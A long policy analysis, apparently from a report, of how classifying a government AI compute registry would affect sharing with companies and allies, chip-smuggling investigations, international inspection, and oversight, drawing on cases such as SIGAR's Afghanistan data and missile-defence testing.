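A government that classified some of its compute registry could still let companies take part. Clearing a few people at each company would be cheap, since 15 companies nominating three people each would give the government only 45 to check. It would need to start before the registry opened, because even a Secret clearance can take months, and it would need to help small companies find somewhere to read the classified material. But three cleared people cannot protect a data centre by themselves, so officials should also send a version of each warning that uncleared staff can read, with the sensitive parts removed. An engineer needs to know which switch to replace and how soon, but not who supplied the information.

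If the classification guide made every chip count Secret, an official could not lawfully send a company's own count back to its uncleared staff for checking. The guide could instead classify only the combined file and leave each company's entry unclassified but confidential by law. The department could then show each company its entry on a secure website and have it confirm the figures once a year. Officials could keep their own additions, such as a ranking of sites by vulnerability, in the classified file. A company would still want a way to dispute a bad ranking, and the department could give it a short unclassified summary to respond to.

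The best reason for keeping a reporting threshold secret is that companies may design around a published one. Nvidia designed around a published export limit after the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. The rules covered powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so the company sold China a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400. Officials rewrote the rules a year later. A cloud company could likewise build two clusters that each fell just short of a reporting threshold. The government could require companies to add together nearby clusters under the same owner, which is easier than administering a secret rule.

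A secret threshold is just about workable in a voluntary scheme, because a developer can ask whether its model is covered. It would be much harder to defend in a compulsory registry. Under the Defense Production Act, someone who wilfully fails to report can go to prison for up to a year, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had wilfully broken a rule it had never seen. In 2006 a federal appeals court did uphold an unpublished rule on showing identification at airports, partly because airline staff had told the passenger what he had to do. The Commerce Department could notify companies one by one in the same way, but it would need the registry to find out which ones had enough chips.

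## Sharing records with allies and export-control partners

A foreign customs officer might need only one line from a compute registry to find diverted chips. Classification could stop an American official from sending it, just as it could stop the official from sharing records with a company's uncleared engineers. The United States shares classified information with other governments, but the process is slow and comes with conditions. Export-control officials would need to use it often, because the chips they are looking for tend to be abroad. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with the company's chips into China.

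### The search for a missing shipment

Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security licensed the export of 2,500 servers containing 20,000 chips to a cloud company in Malaysia, and the company says the servers never arrived. They were last known to be in a warehouse near Singapore's airport, and the Bureau wants Singapore Customs to search it. The Bureau would send a record with the warehouse's address, the air waybill number, the freight agent's name and the servers' serial numbers.

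If the record is unclassified and no law restricts it, the Bureau's officer in Singapore can send it to Singapore Customs that afternoon. Customs can then show it to the warehouse manager, the airline and the Malaysian police. If the case goes to trial, prosecutors can present it to a judge.

If export-control law made the records confidential, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that releasing the information was in the national interest before it could be shared. The Secretary could probably make that finding in advance for a class of cases, such as diverted shipments. The United States also has customs agreements with dozens of governments, including Singapore's, that limit how each side may use the other's information.

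Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, on which the 2024 draft rule relied, would make sharing harder because disclosure requires a presidential finding about the national defence. Presidents can delegate such decisions, but the section makes no provision for allies, and a few missing crates would be an unusual basis for such a finding. A record with this protection could even be harder to send to Singapore than a classified one, because officials have an established procedure for sharing classified records.

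That procedure starts with a general security agreement, in which two governments promise to guard each other's secrets about as well as their own, to use them only for the agreed purpose, and not to pass them on. Without one, officials would have to negotiate a special arrangement first.

An authorised official must then approve the disclosure. For classified military information, the US National Disclosure Policy requires that sharing fit American foreign policy and military aims, that the recipient be able to protect the information, and that the benefit to the United States at least match the information's value. Officials may share only what the purpose requires. The Commerce Department would presumably apply similar tests to its own records. If an intelligence agency had supplied part of the record under originator control, which bars anyone from passing on a secret without its supplier's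 consent, Commerce would also need that agency's approval.

Singapore would have to name officers who have clearances and need the record for this case. Embassy staff would deliver the record in person or through an approved encrypted system, and the officers would have to store it in a safe or on an approved computer.

The officers would then find the record awkward to use. The team searching the warehouse may have no clearances, and the freight agent has none. If a lorry has taken the crates across the causeway to Malaysia, Singapore cannot give the Malaysian police the serial numbers until Washington agrees, because the record is under originator control. A prosecutor might not be able to produce the record in open court. Delays matter because a cargo plane can get from Singapore to Hong Kong in about four hours.

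In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and that ministers thought might contain Nvidia chips. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination and had asked the American and Malaysian authorities for information. An investigator in that position needs information that can be shared with police in another country and then used in court.

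The usual remedy is to write a releasable version of the secret record that omits the sensitive parts. For the missing servers, it might give the waybill and serial numbers but not how the Bureau learned that the shipment had stopped in Singapore. An official can write this version quickly only if the classification guide already treats the waybill and serial numbers as unclassified. If the guide makes every serial number Secret, someone with the authority to declassify them must do so first. A guide could avoid this delay by making the full list of serial numbers Secret but leaving the numbers of any one missing consignment unclassified.

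### Which partners have security agreements

Some of the governments that matter most for AI chips are in countries that make the chips or chipmaking equipment, while others are in countries that buy chips or handle them in transit.

| Government | Role in the supply of AI chips | General security agreement with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes most advanced AI chips | No ordinary treaty, since the two have no diplomatic relations; arrangements go through unofficial offices |
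| Netherlands | Home of ASML, whose machines print the finest patterns on chips | Yes |
| Japan | Makes chipmaking equipment and materials | Yes, since 2007 |
| South Korea | Makes most of the fast memory that AI chips use | Yes, since 1987 |
| Singapore | Trading hub with its own data centres | Yes |
| Malaysia | Hosts many new data centres | Unclear from public records |
| Gulf states | Buy chips in very large numbers | Varies, and not every agreement is public |

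The United States has its strongest agreements for sharing classified information with countries where it least needs help finding smuggled chips. A Dutch official with a clearance can read a good deal of classified American information, but investigators are unlikely to find many diverted servers in the Netherlands. Malaysia is a likelier place to look. Since July 2025 it has required companies to get a permit before they export or tranship American AI chips, so it has officials who could use serial numbers, whether or not they could receive them as classified information.

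Even a signed agreement might not cover a compute registry. The agreements with Japan and South Korea cover classified *military* information, which may not include a Commerce Department list of chips in commercial data centres. Japan's own law had a similar gap. Its main secrecy law covered defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, and a system of clearances for economic-security information, including supply chains, took effect only in May 2025.

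Two partners that can each receive American secrets also need a way to share secrets with each other. Japan and South Korea signed an agreement to do so in 2016. In August 2019, during a dispute over Japan's export controls on chipmaking materials, South Korea announced that it would end the agreement. It suspended that decision in November, hours before the agreement was due to lapse, but didn't fully restore the agreement until 2023. If an export-control system had depended on the two countries exchanging classified chip records, the dispute would have put it at risk.

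### What allies could not see in space

The American military tracks tens of thousands of satellites and pieces of debris. It publishes the orbits of most of them on a website, leaving out those of American spy satellites. US Space Command also has agreements to share more detailed data with over 30 governments and more than a hundred companies and other organisations. This sharing works because most of the data is unclassified, so satellite operators can get what they need to avoid collisions even though few of their engineers have security clearances.

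The US military has found it much harder to share information about its more sensitive space work. The Pentagon put much of this work in special access programmes, which are closed even to people with Top Secret clearance unless they are on an approved list. John Plumb, then the Pentagon's senior official for space policy, said in January 2024 that allies and partners could not necessarily receive information at that level. Officers from many of these countries already worked beside Americans on space operations, so the extra restrictions were a bigger obstacle than a lack of clearances.

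Plumb was announcing a new policy, signed by Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks, that replaced one about 20 years old. It set minimum classification levels for different kinds of space programme, so the armed services could move some of their work from special access programmes down to Top Secret or lower. He said he hoped this would eventually allow more sharing with allies.

The policy did not automatically release anything to allies or the public. After a programme moves down to Top Secret, someone still has to decide which countries may see it, and a marking that bars all foreign nationals can keep it from every ally. The policy itself is classified, and outsiders cannot easily judge how much more allies have been able to see since then.

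Officials setting up a compute registry would need to decide how highly to classify its records and which foreign governments could receive them. If the registry's classification guide marked site capacities Secret and listed the governments that could have them, an official could share a figure with Japan in a day or two. If the guide didn't cover foreign release, officials would tend to choose the cautious marking, and each exception would need its own request. The comparison with satellites is otherwise fairly loose, since how a satellite dodges an attack is more sensitive than how many chips are in a building.

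### Location records under the Chip Security Act

In December 2026, the bill in Congress closest to a compute registry was the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere they should not be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening export controls.

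The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July senators were planning to put it in their version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two related bills to the final defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's description of this as a significant endorsement. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The bill was likely to pass, but on 4 December the text of the package was still to come, and the bill's wording could change.

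The Act would let Commerce choose among several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. The industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could of course track the chips.

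The signals work by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, since the message has to go there and back. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. Scher and Thiergart point out that this method may reveal only a chip's general location, and that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer. The imprecision is an advantage for sharing, because a message to Malaysia that a chip had stopped answering from within 1,000 kilometres would give its customs service a place to start asking questions without identifying any compliant data centre.

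Several parties would hold the resulting records. The operator would know where its own chips were. Nvidia would also know a good deal, because on 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company presented this as a way to combat smuggling and was also implementing new American rules on remote access that affect Malaysia and Singapore. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these customers will have to use the software to prove where their chips are.

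It is less clear what records the government itself would hold. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the text that the House committee passed. Within a year of the Act becoming law, Commerce would have to issue a rule under which the Bureau of Industry and Security would be notified whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or someone had tampered with it. That would give the Bureau a list of suspicious cases. An earlier version, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), put a duty to notify on companies that held export licences.

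A separate section would allow, but not require, Commerce to record where each advanced chip is after export and who uses it. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could help verify a future treaty. If Commerce kept such a record, it would have much of a compute registry for chips abroad but nothing comparable for chips in the United States.

None of the provisions that Rehman quotes specifies whether Commerce should share these records with the countries where the chips are. Export-control confidentiality would presumably cover the records, which would leave the choice to the Secretary. Classifying the whole file would be hard to justify to a host government. Malaysian officials could ask local operators for the same serial numbers, and they might well resent not being allowed to read an American list of computers in Johor. There is a stronger case for keeping the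 Bureau's suspicions secret, since a corrupt official who learned of them could warn smugglers in time to move the chips.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors guard declarations

Governments, even rivals, have shared lists of dangerous sites with each other for decades. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates and diagrams of missile sites in a classified annex that the public could not read. This works for two governments with a few officials each, but when a hundred governments take part, an international body has to hold the records.

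The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Under its standard agreement, from the early 1970s, it must request only the information it needs and may not publish what it learns or pass it to another government. It may, however, give its governing board specific information that the board needs, and publish summary figures for nuclear material if the board and the countries concerned agree. Staff may see a file only if their duties require it.

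A country can keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises and let IAEA inspectors study them there. A stricter agreement, introduced by the IAEA in 1997, adds "managed access", which lets a country cover equipment or choose the route through a building as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Under similar rules, a data centre inspector might count the racks without seeing customers' names on the screens.

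Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their relevant chemical plants every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Convention's confidentiality annex gives all other members a right to those declarations, so that each can judge whether the rest are complying. Members must protect the information they receive, and the country that supplies it rates its sensitivity on the OPCW's scale of Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected.

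Under the annex, staff also sign personal secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Inspectors should take away as little confidential information as they can, and staff should, where feasible, store it in a form that does not directly identify the plant. If someone appears to have leaked a file, the director-general must investigate, and a special commission can settle disputes between a member and the organisation.

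American chemical companies send their declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would probably also run a compute registry. Congress protected the companies' confidential business information by statute in 1998, and the United States passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has more than 190 members. So the Bureau already has experience collecting facility-level data from private companies and sharing it abroad without classifying it under American rules.

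Neither system is leakproof. The IAEA's reports to member governments on Iran routinely reach journalists within hours. In 2009 the US Government Printing Office accidentally posted online a 266-page draft list of American civilian nuclear sites and activities that officials had prepared for the IAEA. The list was unclassified but carried an IAEA marking, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", that has no legal meaning in the United States. GAO traced the mistake partly to confusion about how staff should handle the document. If the United States shared a compute registry through an international body, the registry would need a US marking as well as that body's own.

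Nuclear and chemical declarations also remain useful longer than chip records, since a reactor stays in one place for fifty years. But a foreign company could learn more of commercial value from a rival's chip purchases than from knowing that the rival has a chlorine plant.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors can sometimes check a country's records without receiving all of them. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 to stop the development of superintelligent AI, each country's own authorities would collect complete sales records from chip makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check limited samples of those records.

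Inspectors can detect widespread cheating from a small sample of records. Suppose a country has 10,000 sales records and has falsified 100 of them. If inspectors read 300 at random, or 3 per cent of the file, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 10 records are false, that chance falls to about a quarter, and inspectors would need to read roughly 2,600 records to raise it to 95 per cent. Ten records could still cover an enormous number of chips if each is for a whole data centre, so inspectors would probably want to read the records of all the largest sales and sample the rest.

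The inspectors must choose the sample, and the country must be unable to change the file once it knows their choice. The country could first hand over a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code calculated from the text that would no longer match if anyone altered a digit. Sampling the records also cannot find a sale that nobody recorded. To find one, inspectors would have to pick chips in a data hall and ask for the paperwork for their serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count chips on site and set up cameras to check that they stay there, which would require access to the buildings but no new technology.

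The draft treaty applies this restraint only to sales. Within 120 days, each country would also have to give the international body a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and networking, and countries would have to update it at least every 90 days. China and the United States would jointly run the council that oversees the body. American officials who worry about Chinese intelligence reading a compute registry would therefore have to send a more detailed one to a body that China helps oversee. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information, but they consider the danger from superintelligence worse.

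Under a more limited agreement, inspectors could sample the cluster records too. Each government would keep its full registry at home and publish or exchange only totals. Inspectors would visit a few sites of their choice and check the entries against the racks. A government could classify its full registry, provided it could quickly release the entries that inspectors picked.

### When partners insist on secrecy

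So far, secrecy has mainly been an obstacle to sharing, but a partner can also make it a condition of taking part. A Taiwanese ministry might be willing to report how many chips local factories had shipped to each country, but only if the figures would not end up in an American newspaper after a records request.

The Commerce Department has met this reluctance before. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, it asked semiconductor companies to answer a voluntary questionnaire about their stocks, orders and largest customers, and offered to keep business secrets confidential. South Korea's government raised concerns about the request. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, replied but said it had disclosed no data on specific customers, and South Korean manufacturers also held back sensitive details. The promise of confidentiality was not enough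 to get the customer data, which was the most useful information requested. Classification probably would not have done better, because the companies had reason to worry about how American officials would use the answers as well as about leaks.

Partner governments have a stronger legal reason to prefer classification. A federal law lets the Defense and Energy Departments and the Coast Guard refuse requests for unclassified information that a foreign government gave them in confidence, but it doesn't cover the Commerce Department. Export-control confidentiality might protect some of what a partner sends Commerce, but classification is currently the surest way to protect all of it. Congress could instead extend the law to Commerce.

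American officials must also protect a foreign government's secrets at least as well as that government does. Several allies have a level below Confidential, usually called Restricted, that has no American equivalent. The United States generally handles such material as Confidential, though with lighter rules on storage and access. Some of a partner's chip records would therefore arrive as classified information, even if the Commerce Department would not have classified them itself.

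The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses, offers a looser alternative. Its members tell each other about licences they have refused, and treat what they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications. The group itself would be a poor place to exchange chip records, because although Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong to it, so does Russia, while Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states do not. But a smaller group could copy its confidentiality rule without first agreeing on clearances.

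Commerce should keep any foreign secrets it accepts out of the main file, in a separate annex for each partner. If it merged figures from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands with its own, originator control would require the consent of all three before it could send the combined table to Singapore, and one refusal would hold up the American entries too. With separate annexes, Commerce could send its own records at once and ask about the others later.

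## How overclassification has hampered other oversight regimes

Even if the Commerce Department wrote a careful classification guide for a compute registry that made cyber defences Secret and left site addresses open, its staff might still classify nearly everything. The rules tell officials to leave doubtful items unclassified, but officials across the US government classify more than the rules allow. In Afghanistan, weapons testing and missile defence, officials restricted access to records that auditors, Congress or the public had been using to check the government's work.

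### Why officials classify too much

Most analysts at the department who were not sure whether a chip count is Secret would mark it Secret. They could lose their clearance and their job for wrongly leaving the marking off, but probably nobody would ever notice if they added it unnecessarily.

Under the 2009 executive order, officials can face the same sanctions for classifying information needlessly as for disclosing it without authorization, but agencies hardly ever punish needless classification. In 2011, J. William Leonard, a former director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), filed a formal complaint that the NSA had classified an e-mail that did little more than congratulate staff. Prosecutors had used the e-mail in an Espionage Act case. Leonard asked for sanctions against the officials responsible, but ISOO refused in 2012.

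Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired a commission on government secrecy that reported in 1997. It found that leaks had become almost routine and concluded that the government could protect its secrets better if it had fewer of them, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997).

*Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, traces much of the overclassification to people who never formally decide that anything is secret. Officials with the authority to classify new information accounted for only 6 per cent of classification actions. In the other 94 per cent, someone copied a marking from an older document or followed a classification guide. About three million government and contractor employees could do this. Most had little or no formal training, and few agencies required them to put their names on what they classified.

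The commission found that one intelligence agency had classified a memo about a "family day", when relatives could visit the office, because the person who signed it was under cover. Without the name, the memo would have been unclassified. A company's quarterly report to a compute registry could likewise be classified in full if one line described a weakness in the company's network.

The commission wanted Congress to write the basic rules into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* describes the bill that followed, the Government Secrecy Act, which Congress never passed.

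In 2004 the 9/11 Commission examined why agencies had not pooled what they knew before the attacks. It found that officials could be penalised for sharing too much information but not for sharing too little, and that nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassification. The Center for American Progress noted that the commission also criticised rules that assume an agency can know in advance who will need its information. In the case of the missing servers, nobody would have listed Singapore Customs as needing the information until the shipment disappeared.

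Some of the 9/11 Commission's records are still classified. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings and 17 interview transcripts. The board, which advises the president and Congress, points out that keeping them classified goes against the commission's stated wishes.

Congress tried to change the incentives with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. The Act let agencies consider accurate classification when they awarded cash bonuses, and it required inspectors general to review their agencies' practices by 2013 and again by 2016. In the first round, the Justice Department's inspector general examined a limited sample and found several documents with unclassified information marked as classified, but no sign of widespread misclassification. The Defense Department's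 inspector general also found some overclassification. Both inspectors general mainly checked documents against existing rules and guides, so they were more likely to catch an analyst who had misread a guide than a guide that was too strict.

### How much is overclassified

Nobody has a reliable figure. The Moynihan Commission collected the first four estimates in the table, and two officials offered the others in 2004, during the debate over the 9/11 Commission's findings.

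| Whose estimate | Date | Share of classified information that did not need classifying |
|---|---|---|
| ISOO | For over a decade before 1997 | 1 to 10 per cent of documents |
| Defense Department's inspector general | 1995 | No figure, but the office found no excess of needless classification |
| Staff of two House subcommittees | 1985 | About 90 per cent, under a stricter system that they were proposing |
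| Rodney McDaniel, former executive secretary of the National Security Council | By 1997 | About 90 per cent |
| Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official | 2004 | About half |
| Thomas Kean, chairman of the 9/11 Commission | 2004 | About three-quarters of what he had read |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The House staff counted material that would fail a test not yet in force, while Kean was describing records on one subject, some of them several years old. The lowest figure came from the office that oversaw the classification system. The Moynihan Commission thought that trying to find a precise number might be futile, and that it was more useful to ask why classifiers so seldom thought hard about whether secrecy was needed.

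Inspectors found errors in 34 per cent of the 161 classified documents they examined at five agencies, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The most common error was a missing list of sources. These are the latest official figures, but they mainly measure bad paperwork. They do not establish how often documents are classified unnecessarily, because a document with perfect paperwork may still not need to be secret.

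The appeals panel's results look worse for the agencies, but they are weak evidence of how officials would treat a new registry. The panel reviewed 33 documents that agencies had refused to declassify in full, and it released 20 completely and six in part. However, people appeal when they expect to win, and many of the documents were decades old, including a set about Laos in 1961.

ISOO examined nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and all but one broke at least one rule. Two did not give a classification level for each item. Three lacked specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one inspected agency the guide was sound, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

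The government has already tried cutting the number of people who can create new secrets, from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995 and 1,661 in 2024. Complaints about overclassification have continued, which makes sense if most of it comes from people applying classification guides.

### Figures on the Afghan security forces

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to audit American spending on rebuilding the country. By late 2017 the United States had spent about $121 billion, more than 60 per cent of it on the Afghan army and police, according to Defense Daily. From 2009 SIGAR published the size of those forces in its quarterly reports, and it later added how many people were leaving and how much of the forces' equipment worked.

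The American-led military command in Kabul first classified these figures in January 2015. It had sent SIGAR its usual unclassified answers on 29 December. Five days later it announced plans to classify many of them retroactively, and by mid-January it would let SIGAR publish only three (The Washington Times, 2015). The newly classified answers included total U.S. spending on Afghan police salaries and the use of $25 million meant for women in the Afghan army (Federation of American Scientists, 2015).

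General John Campbell, the commander, defended the classification in a memo quoted by Stars and Stripes (2015), writing that lives were at stake and that opposing forces could use the information to sharpen their attacks. But he would not comment on why the same kinds of information had been unclassified for six years. It is also hard to see how the Taliban could have used a salary total to plan an attack.

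SIGAR (2015) responded by printing Campbell's memo and the list of questions whose answers it could no longer publish. Less than a week after the report came out, Campbell told John Sopko, the inspector general, that the command had declassified most of the material. Staff could have separated releasable figures from data on the forces' readiness before classifying the material, but according to the command's account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Govt Backtracks on Classifying Afghanistan Data* (2015), they went back and did so afterward. The readiness data stayed classified.

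The second closure, in the autumn of 2017, lasted longer. SIGAR (2017) listed 33 kinds of figures that it could no longer publish in full. The American command had supplied 26 of them unclassified on 21 September, then classified them on 15 October. The Afghan government had classified its casualty figures, and the command agreed to restrict them as foreign government information. For the other 32 kinds, the stated reason was a new interpretation of the command's classification guide.

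Classification had some odd results. The target size of the Afghan army was unclassified by itself but classified beside the army's actual size, because a reader could then work out the shortfall. Yet SIGAR could still publish approximate troop numbers, and in December the Defense Department published the exact targets in its own public report, so anyone could estimate the shortfall by comparing the two. The readiness of army and police equipment became classified, while the readiness of air force planes did not.

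The public could still see that the Afghan forces were shrinking. NPR (2017) reported that they had fallen by roughly 9,000 in a quarter, to about 320,000, with no cause given. Because casualties and attrition were now secret, readers could not tell whether the missing soldiers had died, deserted, or never existed, like the thousands of "ghost" soldiers and police SIGAR had earlier found on the payroll.

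At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Overview of 16 Years of Involvement in Afghanistan* (2018), Sopko testified that the command had not given him a copy of the reinterpreted policy or told him who had classified the material. He said that the Taliban already knew whom they had killed, and that the information was being kept from American taxpayers.

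Secrecy also spread to documents written from classified sources. In 2017 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) finished a report, requested by 93 members of Congress, on how the United States had handled allegations that Afghan units sexually abused children. That July, SIGAR (2017) explained that the whole report was classified because the Pentagon had classified much of the information behind it. A public version came out about seven months after the report was finished.

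In January 2018 the Pentagon went further and told SIGAR not to publish how many districts the Afghan government controlled, although the figures were unclassified. SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2018) called this the first such instruction it had received. The government's share of districts had been falling since SIGAR began reporting it in 2016. The Pentagon soon blamed the restriction on human error, according to BloombergQuint's *Pentagon Says Human Error Muzzled Afghanistan Watchdog's Report*, and the figures came out. In 2019 the command stopped assessing district control because, it said, the assessments were of little use to its commander.

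The 2017 restrictions on data about Afghan forces were only partly lifted. Exact troop numbers became public again in the spring of 2018, but casualty figures and most performance assessments stayed restricted. When the forces collapsed in August 2021, their weakness surprised many Americans. Sopko argued that autumn that the restricted data was nearly everything a person needed to judge whether the army could fight.

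### Weapons-test results in a restricted edition

Officials can do similar damage without classifying anything. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. Each year the office publishes a report on whether new ships, aircraft and missiles work in realistic tests. For decades the public edition often included frank accounts of how frequently a weapon broke down and what the crews thought of it.

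In early 2022 the office began producing two editions. Congress and the Defense Department got the fuller one, marked as controlled unclassified information, and the public got a thinner one. The office reasoned that adversaries could exploit detailed findings. This was plausible for some findings, such as which radar fails in the rain, but is less convincing for figures on how many hours a fighter flies between repairs, which the office had published for years.

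Members of Congress could read the fuller edition without a clearance, so they lost less than they would have under classification. But they could not freely quote it at an open hearing, and independent analysts could no longer compare some programmes from year to year. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, obtained the restricted section on the F-35 fighter and described it publicly in March 2022, but such a leak is a poor substitute for an annual report.

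The office kept issuing two editions in later years and does not appear to have returned to a single full public report. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut its staff by about half, so a shortage of testers may partly explain thinner reports since then.

This case weakens the argument that a government can avoid the problems of secrecy just by making a compute registry confidential by statute instead of classifying it. Officials can overuse a milder marking too, and may do so more easily because they need no special authority to apply it.

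### Missile-defence tests

Both problems arose in missile defence, and GAO had to work around them when it audited the programme. In August 2000 Philip Coyle, then head of the Pentagon's testing office, made 50 recommendations for more realistic tests of a system to shoot down long-range missiles. Congress released his report the following year. Representatives John Tierney and Henry Waxman later asked GAO to check whether the Pentagon had followed his recommendations.

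GAO published its answer in February 2004, but only in general terms. Tierney and Waxman complained the next month that the Pentagon had classified the detailed findings and even the 50 recommendations. The security argument was that a list of gaps in testing would help an attacker. This had some force for GAO's new findings, but almost none for recommendations that people had been able to download for years. Classification kept the public from checking, item by item, whether the Pentagon had fixed the problems its own tester had identified. The Pentagon does not appear to have reversed the decision.

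The Missile Defense Agency's annual budget documents used to list planned flight tests, with their dates and aims. In 2019 the Pentagon removed these details, citing the need to safeguard critical defence information. Outsiders could still learn that a test had happened, because the agency has to warn ships and aircraft and often announces the result. But they could no longer see when a planned test had been postponed or cancelled without announcement.

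GAO's auditors had clearances and could still see the plans. In July 2020 they reported that the agency had carried out only 37 per cent of its annual testing as originally planned between 2010 and 2019. This figure restored much of the information the public had lost, without revealing any future test dates. However, readers had to trust GAO's calculation, and they would not have had the figure if GAO had not chosen to audit the testing.

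### How far these cases can be trusted

These cases help show how classification damages oversight, but they cannot show how often, because they became well known by going wrong. Officials make an enormous number of classification decisions each year, though ISOO's latest report does not give a total, and most of them probably hamper nobody.

Congress also kept more access than the public did, because SIGAR put the figures it could not publish in a classified annex that cleared members and staff could read. But Sopko complained in 2018 that many members' staff lacked access to it. A senator who knows a secret figure will struggle to use it if an adviser cannot read it, and neither can cite it in a public debate over funding. A classified compute registry would leave most congressional offices in the same position.

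Some of the secrecy probably protected people. If the Taliban had known which army corps had the fewest working vehicles, they would have known where to attack. This is a good reason to classify each corps's readiness but a poor one to classify the national total.

It is also unclear how much publishing the Afghan figures would have changed. American commanders and cleared officials had them all along and still misjudged how long the Afghan army would last. More public scrutiny might have forced a more careful assessment, but nobody can test that.

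### Secret reactors with effective oversight

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme has combined strict secrecy with effective oversight for decades. It has run reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers since the 1950s, and their designs are among the government's most closely guarded technical secrets. The programme reports that it has never had a reactor accident.

Overseers have been able to check the programme for themselves. Civilian nuclear regulators review its new reactor designs in private. In 1991 GAO told Congress that it had examined the programme's laboratories and sites and found no significant deficiencies in environmental, health and safety practices. GAO had repeatedly criticised other parts of the nuclear weapons complex, so a favourable finding from it was not routine.

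The programme also keeps its reactor design secret while publishing results that matter to outsiders. Every year it reports how much radiation its workers received and how much radioactivity its ships and bases released. The Environmental Protection Agency has taken its own samples in harbours that the ships use. Residents of a naval port can therefore learn whether the water is contaminated without knowing the design.

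Responsibility is also unusually clear. One director, normally appointed for eight years, is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, and so cannot easily blame another office or a recent predecessor when something goes wrong.

The comparison is limited because the Navy owns its reactors, whereas private companies would own nearly everything in a compute registry. Much of the public evidence about the Navy's programme also comes from the programme itself. Still, the programme's auditors had access to its secrets, and its neighbours could check the consequences, which the American public could not do with the Afghan army.

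Intelligence agencies have adopted part of this approach. For decades officials resisted publishing the total intelligence budget. The 9/11 Commission recommended disclosing it, Congress required disclosure in 2007, and the government has published the total every year since while keeping nearly all the details secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has also published yearly statistics on secret surveillance since 2014, most recently in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*. These figures let outsiders see whether surveillance is growing, but not whether any particular use of it was justified.

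### Warning signs

The table lists signs of overclassification from the three cases and how each might appear in a compute registry.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | How it might appear in a compute registry |
|---|---|---|
| Officials close long-published figures without describing a new threat | Afghan troop numbers in 2017 | Commerce withdraws national totals after publishing them for five years |
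| One stock reason covers very different items | A "new interpretation" of a guide, for 32 of 33 Afghan items | The same sentence justifies classifying addresses, chip counts and serial numbers |
| The organisation under review controls the marking | The military command in Kabul; the Pentagon's response to GAO in 2004 | The export-control office decides whether the public may know how many licensed chips went missing |
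| Nobody will say who made the decision | Afghan figures in 2017 | A company cannot find out which official classified its entry |
| Officials drop the public version instead of removing the sensitive parts | Assessments of Afghan units, which had usually come with an unclassified edition | Commerce stops its annual summary because one site's entry is sensitive |
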